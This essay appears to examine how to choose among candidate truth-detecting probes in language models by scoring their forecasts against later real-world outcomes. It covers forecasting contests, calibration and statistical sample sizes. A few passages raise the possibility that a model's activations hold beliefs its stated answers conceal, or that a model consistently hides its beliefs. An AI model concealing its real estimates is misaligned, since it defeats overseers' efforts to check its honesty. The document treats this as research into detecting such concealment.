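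Experiments are a second source of observations. Clinical trials suit the test well because their organisers register what they will measure before they start. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that collects predictions before a three-month window opens and scores only the trials whose first results appear during the window. Its two initial test sets, built from past results, contain 605 and 857 questions. GPT-5 scored 71% and 74% on whether a drug would beat its comparator (averaging its accuracy on "yes" and "no" outcomes), so these trial results are partly predictable. It was laborious to check that nobody had published a result earlier. In a manual check of 50 trials, the researchers found a blurry LinkedIn photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, and dropped that trial.

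An experiment's outcome can be more predictable than a model's ordinary answers suggest. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better, using 1,585 pairs with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance, at about 50%, but reached 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs. A probe might also find information that the model's answers don't show.

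The third source is existing data that someone is withholding. According to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), blind challenges such as CASP, in protein structure prediction, have long withheld measurements while teams submit predictions. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) notes that the answers to these challenges cannot be in anyone's training data, although very similar data can be, and that the challenges are expensive to organise. Access rules can also limit tuning. In a challenge described in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), teams sent in code to run on hidden survey data and could submit only five times. As the title suggests, the outcomes remained hard to predict, so withheld data can still fail the condition that the model has some basis for its predictions.

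| Source | Supply | Cost | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting questions | Thousands, or tens of thousands if models write them | Low, mostly checking outcomes | Days to months |
| Experiments not yet run or published | Hundreds of questions per batch for clinical trials | Low if somebody else is paying for the experiment, otherwise high | About three months for trials close to publication, years for new ones |
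| Withheld data | Whatever the owner will hold back | Organising access and security | Almost none |

Withheld data seem the best place to start, because a failed test wastes little time. Forecasting questions are better when many test cases are needed. Experiments are probably closest to the questions people want a truth feature to answer, but researchers who have to pay for them need a way to choose which to run.

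### Future-as-Label

Dated news supplies enough outcomes to train a model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected English-language news articles and discarded any without a clear publication date. They generated each yes-or-no question using only articles from before a chosen cutoff time, and each question concerned an event expected to resolve after it. A separate language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, searched later sources for the outcome without seeing the forecasts. The researchers dropped questions that it could not resolve with high confidence.

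This produced 5,620 questions about events days to weeks ahead. The researchers trained on the 5,120 with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested on the other 500, dated February 2025 or later, and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The model makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt, it reads the earlier articles, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. The reward for an attempt is the log score of its probability minus the average log score of the four attempts. Suppose the event happens and the attempts gave it 90%, 70%, 60% and 30%. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −1.20, and the average is −0.54, so the rewards are +0.44, +0.19, +0.03 and −0.66. Training then makes the first three chains of reasoning more likely and the last one less likely. It also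 rewards lucky guesses, but luck should average out over thousands of questions.

| | Metaculus log score | Metaculus Brier score | Generated questions, log score | Generated questions, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | −0.717 | 0.243 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | −0.700 | 0.239 | −0.705 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | −0.683 | 0.211 | −0.714 | 0.226 |
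| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | −0.598 | 0.198 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the generated ones.

Before training, though, the model's log score was worse than the −0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The results table also doesn't include a constant forecast for comparison. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of yes-or-no Metaculus questions resolve "yes". If that holds for these 293 questions, answering 30% to all of them would give a Brier score of 0.21, the same as the much larger model's. The trained model's score is still about 15% better than this, so it learned more than how often the answer is "yes", but learning that rate could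 account for roughly half of the gain.

Training a model on outcomes changes its weights, so a feature found beforehand may no longer mean the same thing. It also uses up thousands of questions that could have served as fresh evidence. Using outcomes to choose a candidate only involves comparing a few fixed probes, which leaves the model unchanged. The same method of producing questions would work for both.

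### Running the test

1. List the candidates. Save the model's weights and, for each probe, its weights, its layer, the token at which it reads activations and the wording of the questions.
2. Fix each candidate's sign and calibration.
3. Write the questions. Each needs a deadline, a source that will settle it and a rule for unclear cases. Run every candidate on them and record its probabilities.
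4. Register the questions and answers, for example by publishing a hash of the file.
5. Wait for the deadlines to pass.
6. Ask someone who has not seen the candidates' answers to record the outcomes.
7. Score the candidates and update the odds.

Statements whose truth nobody disputes can determine a candidate's sign. Calibrating it requires questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff but before the freeze date, because a model will be overconfident about events it has read about. A common method converts the probe's raw output z to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), choosing a and b to fit the outcomes of those questions. Here a controls how extreme the probabilities are, and b moves them all up or down.

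Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a small forecasting model's answers would turn out to be right. Their chosen probe and the model's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well (0.756 and 0.758, where chance is 0.5). But the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence, so the probe would tend to get the better score. The probe's error rose to 0.140 on unfamiliar questions from Al Jazeera, which suggests that probes should be calibrated on questions similar to those in the test. This experiment is close to scoring candidate truth features on outcomes, but its probes were trained on outcomes rather than found by a search without labels.

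A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Researchers can publish the string at the freeze date and the file after the outcomes are known, so that anyone can check that the two match. The file should include a long random number, because a reader could otherwise recover a set of eight yes-or-no answers by hashing all 256 combinations. Keeping the answers secret stops them from influencing the events or the people who record them.

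To update the odds between candidates A and B, multiply the odds held before the test by the following ratio for every question:

(probability A gave to what happened) / (probability B gave to what happened)

The logarithm of the product of these ratios is A's total log score minus B's. A lead of 2.3 multiplies the odds in A's favour by ten. This assumes the questions are independent pieces of evidence. Eight questions about one election would provide much less evidence than eight unrelated questions.

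### Eight questions and three candidates

The table shows invented probabilities of "yes" from three candidate features. They are a model-belief feature, a human-belief feature, and a feature that represents "nothing will change" and assigns 20% to every question.

| Question | Model belief | Human belief | Nothing will change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two governments sign the trade deal they announced by 30 June? | 15% | 60% | 20% | No |
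| Will the new rocket make its first flight by 1 May, as announced? | 20% | 65% | 20% | No |
| Will the migraine drug beat placebo on the trial's main measure? | 70% | 65% | 20% | Yes |
| Will a second laboratory reproduce the new superconductor by December? | 10% | 40% | 20% | No |
| Will the party leader resign by 31 August? | 30% | 30% | 20% | No |
| Will the sealed survey show lower car ownership than the previous one? | 65% | 30% | 20% | Yes |
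| Will the central bank change its interest rate in April? | 10% | 10% | 20% | No |
| Will the sealed measurement show that the mutation weakens the protein's binding? | 60% | 40% | 20% | No |
| **Right side of 50%** | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | |
| **Total log score** | −2.66 | −5.08 | −4.56 | |

If the three candidates started out equally likely, the model-belief feature now has a probability of 81%, "nothing will change" has 12% and the human-belief feature has 7%. The resignation and the interest rate didn't help distinguish model belief from human belief, because both features gave the same probabilities for them. About 80% of the model-belief feature's lead over the human-belief feature comes from the four questions on which they favored different answers (the trade deal, the rocket, the survey and the mutation), even though the model-belief feature was wrong about the mutation.

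### When most answers are "no"

The "nothing will change" candidate came second without using any information about the individual questions. It benefited from a low base rate, meaning that only 25% of the questions resolved "yes".

Real questions are often just as lopsided. In Murphy's two samples, 14% and 11% of the questions from prediction sites resolved "yes". Answering 12% to all such questions would give a Brier score of about 0.11, much better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The imbalance arises partly because plans slip. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces something, questions about whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve "no". According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, Polymarket's own figures show that 73.3% of its markets resolved "no". The bot still loses money, presumably because the prices already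 allow for the base rate.

Questions generated from news can be biased in the opposite direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to a suspiciously specific question is probably "yes".

One remedy is to compare every candidate with a constant forecast at the base rate, estimated from earlier questions. If researchers had expected 25% in the example, this baseline would have scored −4.50. The model-belief feature beats it by 1.84, while "nothing will change" scores slightly below it. The baseline should depend on the type of question. Murphy's samples included 20 questions on whether a vaccine for some disease would appear within months, which all resolved "no", and five on whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, which all resolved "yes". With a single base rate for all 25, a feature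 that only recognised the type of question would appear to encode knowledge of the outcomes.

The other remedy is to balance the questions. If four of the eight events had happened, "nothing will change" would have scored −7.33, well below the −5.55 for answering 50% every time. If a set is already lopsided, researchers can average the accuracy on "yes" outcomes with the accuracy on "no" outcomes, as Wang and colleagues do. This gives 92% for model belief, 58% for human belief and 50% for "nothing will change".

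The outcomes must be balanced between change and no change, as well as between "yes" and "no" answers. A feature that favours the word "no" fails when "Will the leader resign?" is reworded as "Will the leader stay?", but a feature for "nothing will change" switches its answer from "no" to "yes". In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) had a model write one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" from each article. This balances only the words, and is possible only when the answers are already known.

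Researchers can ask whether a future quantity will end up above the middle of its expected range, or which of two new treatments will do better. A feature that tracks "nothing will change" is of little use in predicting either answer. Answers to comparisons can still favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and counted a prediction as wrong if it changed with the order.

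## Do models foresee outcomes that people do not?

Outcomes can separate the model-belief feature from the human-belief feature only if the two give different forecasts, so the test cannot work on a model whose forecasts match those of informed people. Outcomes will pick out the model-belief feature only if the model is also right more often than people on the questions where they disagree. Suppose a model and a panel of people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 right. If they miss the same 20, they never disagree. If they have no misses in common, they disagree on 40 questions and each is right on 20 of them, so the outcomes do not favour either feature.

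A model that has learned what people expect should be able to foresee some outcomes that they do not, since it can start from their opinion and depart from it only when there is good reason to. The best evidence on whether real models do this comes from public contests between AI systems and human forecasters. These contests score written forecasts rather than internal features, so they provide only indirect evidence about candidate truth features.

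### ForecastBench

In each round of ForecastBench, AI systems forecast the answers to 500 new questions before anybody knows them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes the design in detail. Half the questions are market questions, which come from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and often concern one-off events. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, from templates and regularly updated data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. For market questions, the forecasters also see a price, which is the probability that the site's users gave the event ten days before the forecasts are due.

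Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, were still more accurate than the best language model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd, behind the leading models.

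The superforecasters' lead lasted until mid-2026. ForecastBench now reports an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after adjusting for question difficulty. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, as noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that one from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. By 11 August that system led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

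Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and the AI systems answered none of them. The adjustment for difficulty is meant to make the scores comparable, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The institute thinks the results fit a tie better than an AI victory.

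For choosing among candidate truth features, the market price is a more useful comparison than the superforecasters because it sums up what many people believe. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts, most of them from AI systems, with the price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The systems saw a price from ten days earlier, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating that older price. Most of these systems evidently departed from public opinion at times without a good reason. If their written forecasts reflect their beliefs, an outcome test on these questions would favour the human-belief feature over the model-belief feature.

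Cassi's system and the superforecasters are possible exceptions, with Brier scores better than the market price's by 0.022 and 0.017. Neither difference remains significant after the correction. Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems fair, but it still leaves only one AI system out of several hundred with reasonable evidence that it predicted outcomes better than the market.

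Among the 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. These systems may have copied the price instead of forecasting, or they may have reached the same view independently. In both cases, their forecasts would be of little use for separating model belief from human belief.

The Institute also runs simple baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. They score 68.1 when given the price, below the 70.9 they would get by repeating it. Their score falls to 51.5 without the price, close to the 50 they would get by answering 50% to every question. A probe reading an open model that sees only the question would probably also find almost no foresight. Adding recent news to the prompt could help, but researchers would have to remove prices, polls of experts and similar material, because the model's belief might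 otherwise simply follow other people's expectations.

About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for informed disagreement. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. A researcher with thousands of questions to choose from should therefore prefer those with prices near 50%.

### Metaculus FutureEval

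FutureEval is a series of contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. Developers enter programs, called bots, that usually search for news, query one or more language models and combine the answers. Each season, a team of ten hand-picked human forecasters, the Pros, answers around 100 of the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. It also picks the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

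The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, averaged over the questions. For yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% (e^−0.2) of the probability that the Pros gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for all six seasons with a comparison.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Probability bots gave to what happened, relative to Pros |
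|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The Pros still look slightly stronger individually, since four of them beat every bot.

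The best bots have so far tied with the Pros on average, but Wilson's p-value suggests that their forecasts differed, with each side closer to the truth on some questions. An average score of −0.26 gives that p-value if its standard error is about 3.2 points. With around 100 questions, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 32 points across questions. The bots would then typically have given the actual outcome a probability either about 27% lower or about 38% higher than the Pros did. This is a rough calculation, and a few extreme questions could account for much of the variation.

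Other results from late 2026 are a little better for AI. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that had a bot in the previous Cup. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

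The specialised systems are hard to probe, however. They may combine several models and many searches, so no single set of activations contains the final forecast. Researchers would have to read the features of one model, preferably after giving it the news that the whole system collected. If Alexander is right about the six-month lag, the strongest single models should be close to the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. But only the developers can read the activations of most of these models.

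How hard the test is also depends on whose opinion the human-belief feature represents. The test is easier if the feature represents what an average member of the public would say, because the 2025 results already show some gap between the public's forecasts and the models'. It is harder if the feature represents the view of the best-informed people, who tied with models in the 2026 contests.

### Results of experiments

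Crowds of practised forecasters are hard to beat on elections and interest rates. For an unpublished experiment, there may be no such crowd, and experts may have little to go on. There is less evidence on whether models predict research results better than people do, and it is mixed. In *SciPredict*, human experts beat the models on the outcomes the experts considered foreseeable. But on pairs of AI research ideas about language processing, a system trained by Wen and colleagues, which could also search earlier papers, picked the better idea 64.4% of the time. Human experts picked it 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

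On those pairs, the system predicted outcomes that informed people did not, as the test requires, but only after training on older pairs. That training either taught the model something new about which ideas work or taught it to use information already in its activations. A label-free search of the model from before that training would find something only in the second case. Researchers could check by running this search and scoring the candidates on the same pairs.

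Social-science experiments are a promising source of similar questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used an existing collection of survey experiments. Smolin and Wilder gave models a full description of what participants saw in two conditions and asked which condition would have the higher average result. Researchers could easily ask people the same questions. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers were consistent with one another, so their study does not show whether models foresee these results better than people do.

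The clearest cases of models finding answers that people did not have come from mathematics, where models have solved important open problems. A conjecture that a model has settled in a still-unreleased proof would make an excellent disagreement question if most mathematicians expected the opposite result. But such cases are rare, and models find these proofs through long chains of reasoning, so activations recorded when the model first reads the conjecture may contain no information about the answer.

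### Do activations hold more than the model says?

Forecasting contests score only a system's written forecasts. If a model's activations held better forecasts than its answers, a probe could predict outcomes that people miss, even when the model's stated forecasts are ordinary. Otherwise, researchers could just ask the model, as long as it answers honestly.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. A linear model fitted to a language model's activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own answers, especially the less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, including one that reasons at length before answering. In some cases, a linear model trained on other statistics could also estimate one for which it had no labelled examples.

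The study that reads correctness from an average displacement over fifty labelled examples is harder to interpret. It has appeared under two titles that suggest opposite conclusions, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* and *Correctness Is a Direction*. Under the second title, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that the displacement direction beat the model's own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer wrongly.

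The sceptical title seems closer to the truth. The direction was fitted to fifty labelled examples, while the model's probabilities were used without any. The comparison also scored each answer separately by the probability of its wording, which is a poor measure of what a model would say. Models usually do much better when they choose from a list of all the options. In a more realistic test, Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%.

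Studies with stronger baselines find smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how well different signals rank a model's correct answers above its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to information from the model's output raised the score by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. On a second task, where the output-based ranking was already nearly perfect, the gains were 0.004 or less. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a baseline built only from features of the question, such as its subject and difficulty. Activations predicted correctness at most three percentage points better than this baseline, a difference within the noise, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

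The same paper offers an explanation. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must contain that decision. Whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model may not represent it. This is reasonable, but a model can still represent how likely it is to be right, and the gains in *Detecting Errors* suggest that it sometimes represents this slightly better than its output shows.

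It is also unclear how much of the signal concerns the model's own knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations did about as well as probes on a different model's activations. The researchers suspected that this happens because models mostly get the same questions right, so a probe can predict correctness from a question's general difficulty. If so, an evaluation on ordinary questions would hide knowledge specific to that model, just as it hides the difference between model belief and human belief.

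Nearly all of this evidence concerns established facts. The most relevant result for forecasts comes from Sarfati and colleagues, whose probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at ranking its right forecasts above its wrong ones. On current evidence, it is safest to assume that a probe will improve a model's forecasts only slightly. A probe would be useful mainly for checking a model whose stated forecasts might not match its internal estimates.

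### Measuring belief from behaviour

If stated forecasts are nearly as good as activations, they can help identify the model-belief feature. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number between 0 and 1, z, could account for everything a model said and chose in a given case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. Their cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the social-science experiments.

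For each of 500 cases in each area, they put 16 questions to the model. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds that the model says yes are

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b · log[z / (1 − z)]

where a and b are the same in every case but differ between decisions. The ratio −a/b fixes how strong the belief must be before the model says yes, and b determines how sharply its choice changes at that point. After estimating these numbers on one set of cases, they took new cases, inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest.

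For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of z, especially in the strongest models. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement, so the models' behaviour showed no sign of a second belief, such as a separate opinion about what people think. Their activations could still contain one, since none of the 16 questions required the models to use it.

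This suggests a way to choose a candidate without waiting for outcomes. Researchers could infer z from a model's choices on questions where it disagrees with people, then check which candidate truth feature tracks it. The method would fail if the model consistently hides its beliefs, and it would select the human-belief feature if the model acts on popular opinion. It is most useful as a second line of evidence, because if the same candidate best predicts both outcomes and the model's own decisions, both results are easier to trust.

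Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief shifts as it reasons, so a probe that reads activations at the end of the question may miss the belief that guides the final forecast. Researchers should record activations after the reasoning as well, and treat the two readings as separate candidates.

### Statements that are not yet true or false

Most truth probes have only two classes, true and false. This suits a statement about a capital city, but a statement about next year's election may belong to neither. Philosophers have debated this since Aristotle. The practical question is what happens in a model's activations when it processes such a statement.

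Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, conclude that these internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. False answers that draw on real knowledge about the subject produce internal states much like those of correct answers, while false answers without such knowledge form a separate cluster. A forecast is not a recalled fact either, so statements about undecided events could also form their own cluster, separate from the true and false statements that researchers used to find the probe.

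A two-class probe would still give each of these statements a probability. If the cluster lay midway between the true and false statements, every forecast would be near 50%. If it lay closer to the false statements, the probe would rate every event as unlikely. It could then score well if most of the events did not happen, even if it could not tell which ones would.

Contrast pairs offer some protection, because both halves of a pair are equally undecided. Suppose a probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". CCS averages 0.2 with 1 − 0.1 to get 0.55, so the shift that affected both halves cancels out. But this pair has a loss of 0.50, twice the loss for giving 0.5 to both halves, so a search that included many such pairs would move the probe away from outputs like these.

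A third class, for "neither true nor false", would make the problem visible. Suppose a three-class probe gives a statement 6% for true, 4% for false and 90% for neither. The 90% indicates that the probe classifies the event as undecided. The ratio of true to false is three to two, which can be read as a 60% chance that the statement will turn out true. That forecast may be worthless because it depends on a small difference between small numbers, so researchers would need to calibrate it before the freeze date, as they would with any other probe.

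### Nobody seems to have run the test

No published study appears to use later outcomes to choose among candidate truth features. Burns et al. and their critics compared candidates only on questions with known answers. Turtel et al. and Sarfati et al. used outcomes to train a model or a probe, not to choose among candidates found without labels.

One missing piece of evidence is how often, and by how much, label-free candidates in the same model disagree about unresolved questions. Researchers could measure this without waiting for any outcomes. If the candidates in a strong open model nearly always give the same forecasts, the test cannot be used to choose between them. If they often differ, comparing them with human forecasts on the same questions would show whether one of them follows public opinion, and the size of the differences would determine how many outcomes are needed to choose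 between them.

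## How many resolved questions does it take to tell two candidates apart?

The number of resolved questions needed depends mainly on how often the candidates disagree and how consistently the same one is right when they do. Suppose candidates A and B answer yes or no to the same questions. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the questions they disagree on help tell them apart.

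### The paired test

Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. If the two candidates are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Its average is (b + c)/2 and its standard deviation is √(b + c)/2. The distance of b from its average, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

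z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This is McNemar's test. If the candidates are equally accurate, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, apply McNemar's test to 161 cancer patients whose response doctors measured before and after an extra course of treatment. The response was the same both times for 139 patients, so the test uses only the other 22. Of these, 16 improved and 6 got worse, so z is 10/√22 = 2.13, and a difference at least this large would happen by chance 3.3% of the time. With so few disagreements, the version of the test matters. An exact calculation, which treats each change as a fair coin toss, gives 5.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland and colleagues found the exact version needlessly cautious and recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the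 probability of the observed result and gives 3.5% here.

To plan a test, researchers have to decide how large a difference they want to detect and how reliably. Suppose A is right on a share p of the disagreements, and they want an 80% chance (80% power) of a significant result at the 5% level. The required number of disagreements is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The first term in the numerator limits the risk that luck makes one candidate look better when the two are equally good, and the second limits the risk that luck hides A's advantage when A is better. For p = 0.7, the formula gives 47 disagreements. If the candidates agree on 95% of questions, researchers would need about 940 random questions to get that many.

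A's overall accuracy in this example is only two percentage points higher than B's. If researchers scored the candidates on separate sets of questions, they would need about 6,300 questions per candidate to distinguish 81% from 79%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for all comparisons between language models. In the paper's example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing removes a third of the variance. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 969 questions. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by more when the candidates agree on nearly everything.

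Researchers only need to settle the 47 questions on which the two candidates disagree, not all 940. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues reported, that takes about 10 hours instead of 204.

### Why counting odds gives a smaller number

The rule for updating odds gives a different count. Suppose we know that one candidate is right on 70% of disagreements and the other on 30%, but not which is which. Each disagreement that A wins multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each one it loses divides them by the same amount. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847, so if A is the better candidate, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

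0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.34 nats

per disagreement. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so reaching them from even odds takes about 14 disagreements.

| Share of disagreements the better candidate gets right | Paired test, 80% power at the 5% level | Average count to reach odds of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 229 |
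| 60% | 194 | 57 |
| 70% | 47 | 14 |
| 80% | 20 | 6 |

The 99 to 1 standard sounds stricter but needs fewer questions, partly because 14 is an average. After exactly 14 disagreements, the better candidate has only a 58% chance of having reached those odds. Raising that chance to 80% takes 22 disagreements.

Most of the difference arises because the paired test has to rule out the possibility that neither candidate is better, whereas the odds calculation assumes that one is clearly better and only determines which. A 70% share is much harder to distinguish from 50% than from 30%. If we calculate the odds of 70% against 50% instead, each disagreement provides only 0.08 nats of evidence on average, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 56 disagreements.

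The shorter count is therefore risky when the candidates might be equally good. The odds in favor of a candidate reach 99 to 1 once it has won six more disagreements than its rival. If every disagreement is a coin toss, one candidate will still eventually get six ahead, after 36 disagreements on average, and will wrongly be judged better. Fourteen is enough only if researchers have good grounds to think that one candidate is much better on these questions. Few would have such grounds on a first attempt, so 47 is the safer number to plan for.

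### When the candidates give probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers discards information about confidence. If A gives an event 90% and B gives it 55%, both count as "yes". Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

Suppose A is calibrated and gives an event probability p, while B gives it q. The event then happens with probability p, so A's expected log score is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and B's is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). A's expected lead is the difference:

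D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains it with a bet. A bookmaker offers even odds on a coin, but a gambler knows that it lands heads 60% of the time. The gambler's money grows fastest if he bets 20% of it on heads at every toss. Its logarithm then grows on average by the divergence between 60% and 50%, which is 0.02 nats, or about 2% per toss. At that rate, the money multiplies by 99 in about 230 tosses. Likewise, reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a candidate that correctly forecasts 60% over one that forecasts 50% takes about 230 independent questions. Even then, the better candidate has about a 6% chance of being behind.

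| Calibrated forecast | Rival forecast | Divergence (nats) | Questions for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 228 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 56 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 13 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.051 | 91 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.339 | 14 |

For small gaps, the divergence is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. A ten-point gap also takes fewer questions to detect when the probabilities are near 0 or 1 than when they are near 0.5.

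These figures depend on A being calibrated. If an event has a 60% chance and A says 70%, A's expected score is slightly worse than that of a rival that says 50%. Extreme forecasts are riskier still. If A gave 0.1% to something that happened and B gave it 50%, that one outcome shifts the odds by a factor of 500 in B's favor. Researchers can limit this effect by keeping every candidate's probabilities between 1% and 99% before the freeze date.

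The Brier score avoids such extremes but requires a similar number of questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that the difference between two candidates' Brier scores on one question has variance 4r(1 − r)(p − q)², where p and q are their forecasts and r is the event's true chance. If the forecasts typically differ by 15 points and events are near 50%, a one-sided test with 80% power needs about 350 questions to detect an average lead of 0.02, and about 1,400 to detect 0.01. The smaller lead could arise if one candidate were 4 points too low and the other 11 too high. MacKay gives a similar warning about short contests. Over 100 questions about events with a 50% chance, a forecaster who is always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

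### Questions with a shared cause

All these counts assume independent questions, but a single surprise can decide most questions about one election. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences between the candidates' scores have correlation ρ within a group, the variance of the average difference rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or nearly 3,500 instead of 940. The original 940 are worth only about 254 independent questions. Writing more questions about the same election helps very little. Ten of them are worth 2.7 independent questions, and however many there are, they are never worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

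A shared cause matters mainly when A's wins over B are concentrated in a few groups of related questions. For example, candidates that disagree about who will win an election will probably disagree on most of the questions that depend on the result. The simplest precaution is to use at most one disagreement question from each group. If that leaves too few questions, researchers can add up the score differences within each group and treat each total as one observation.

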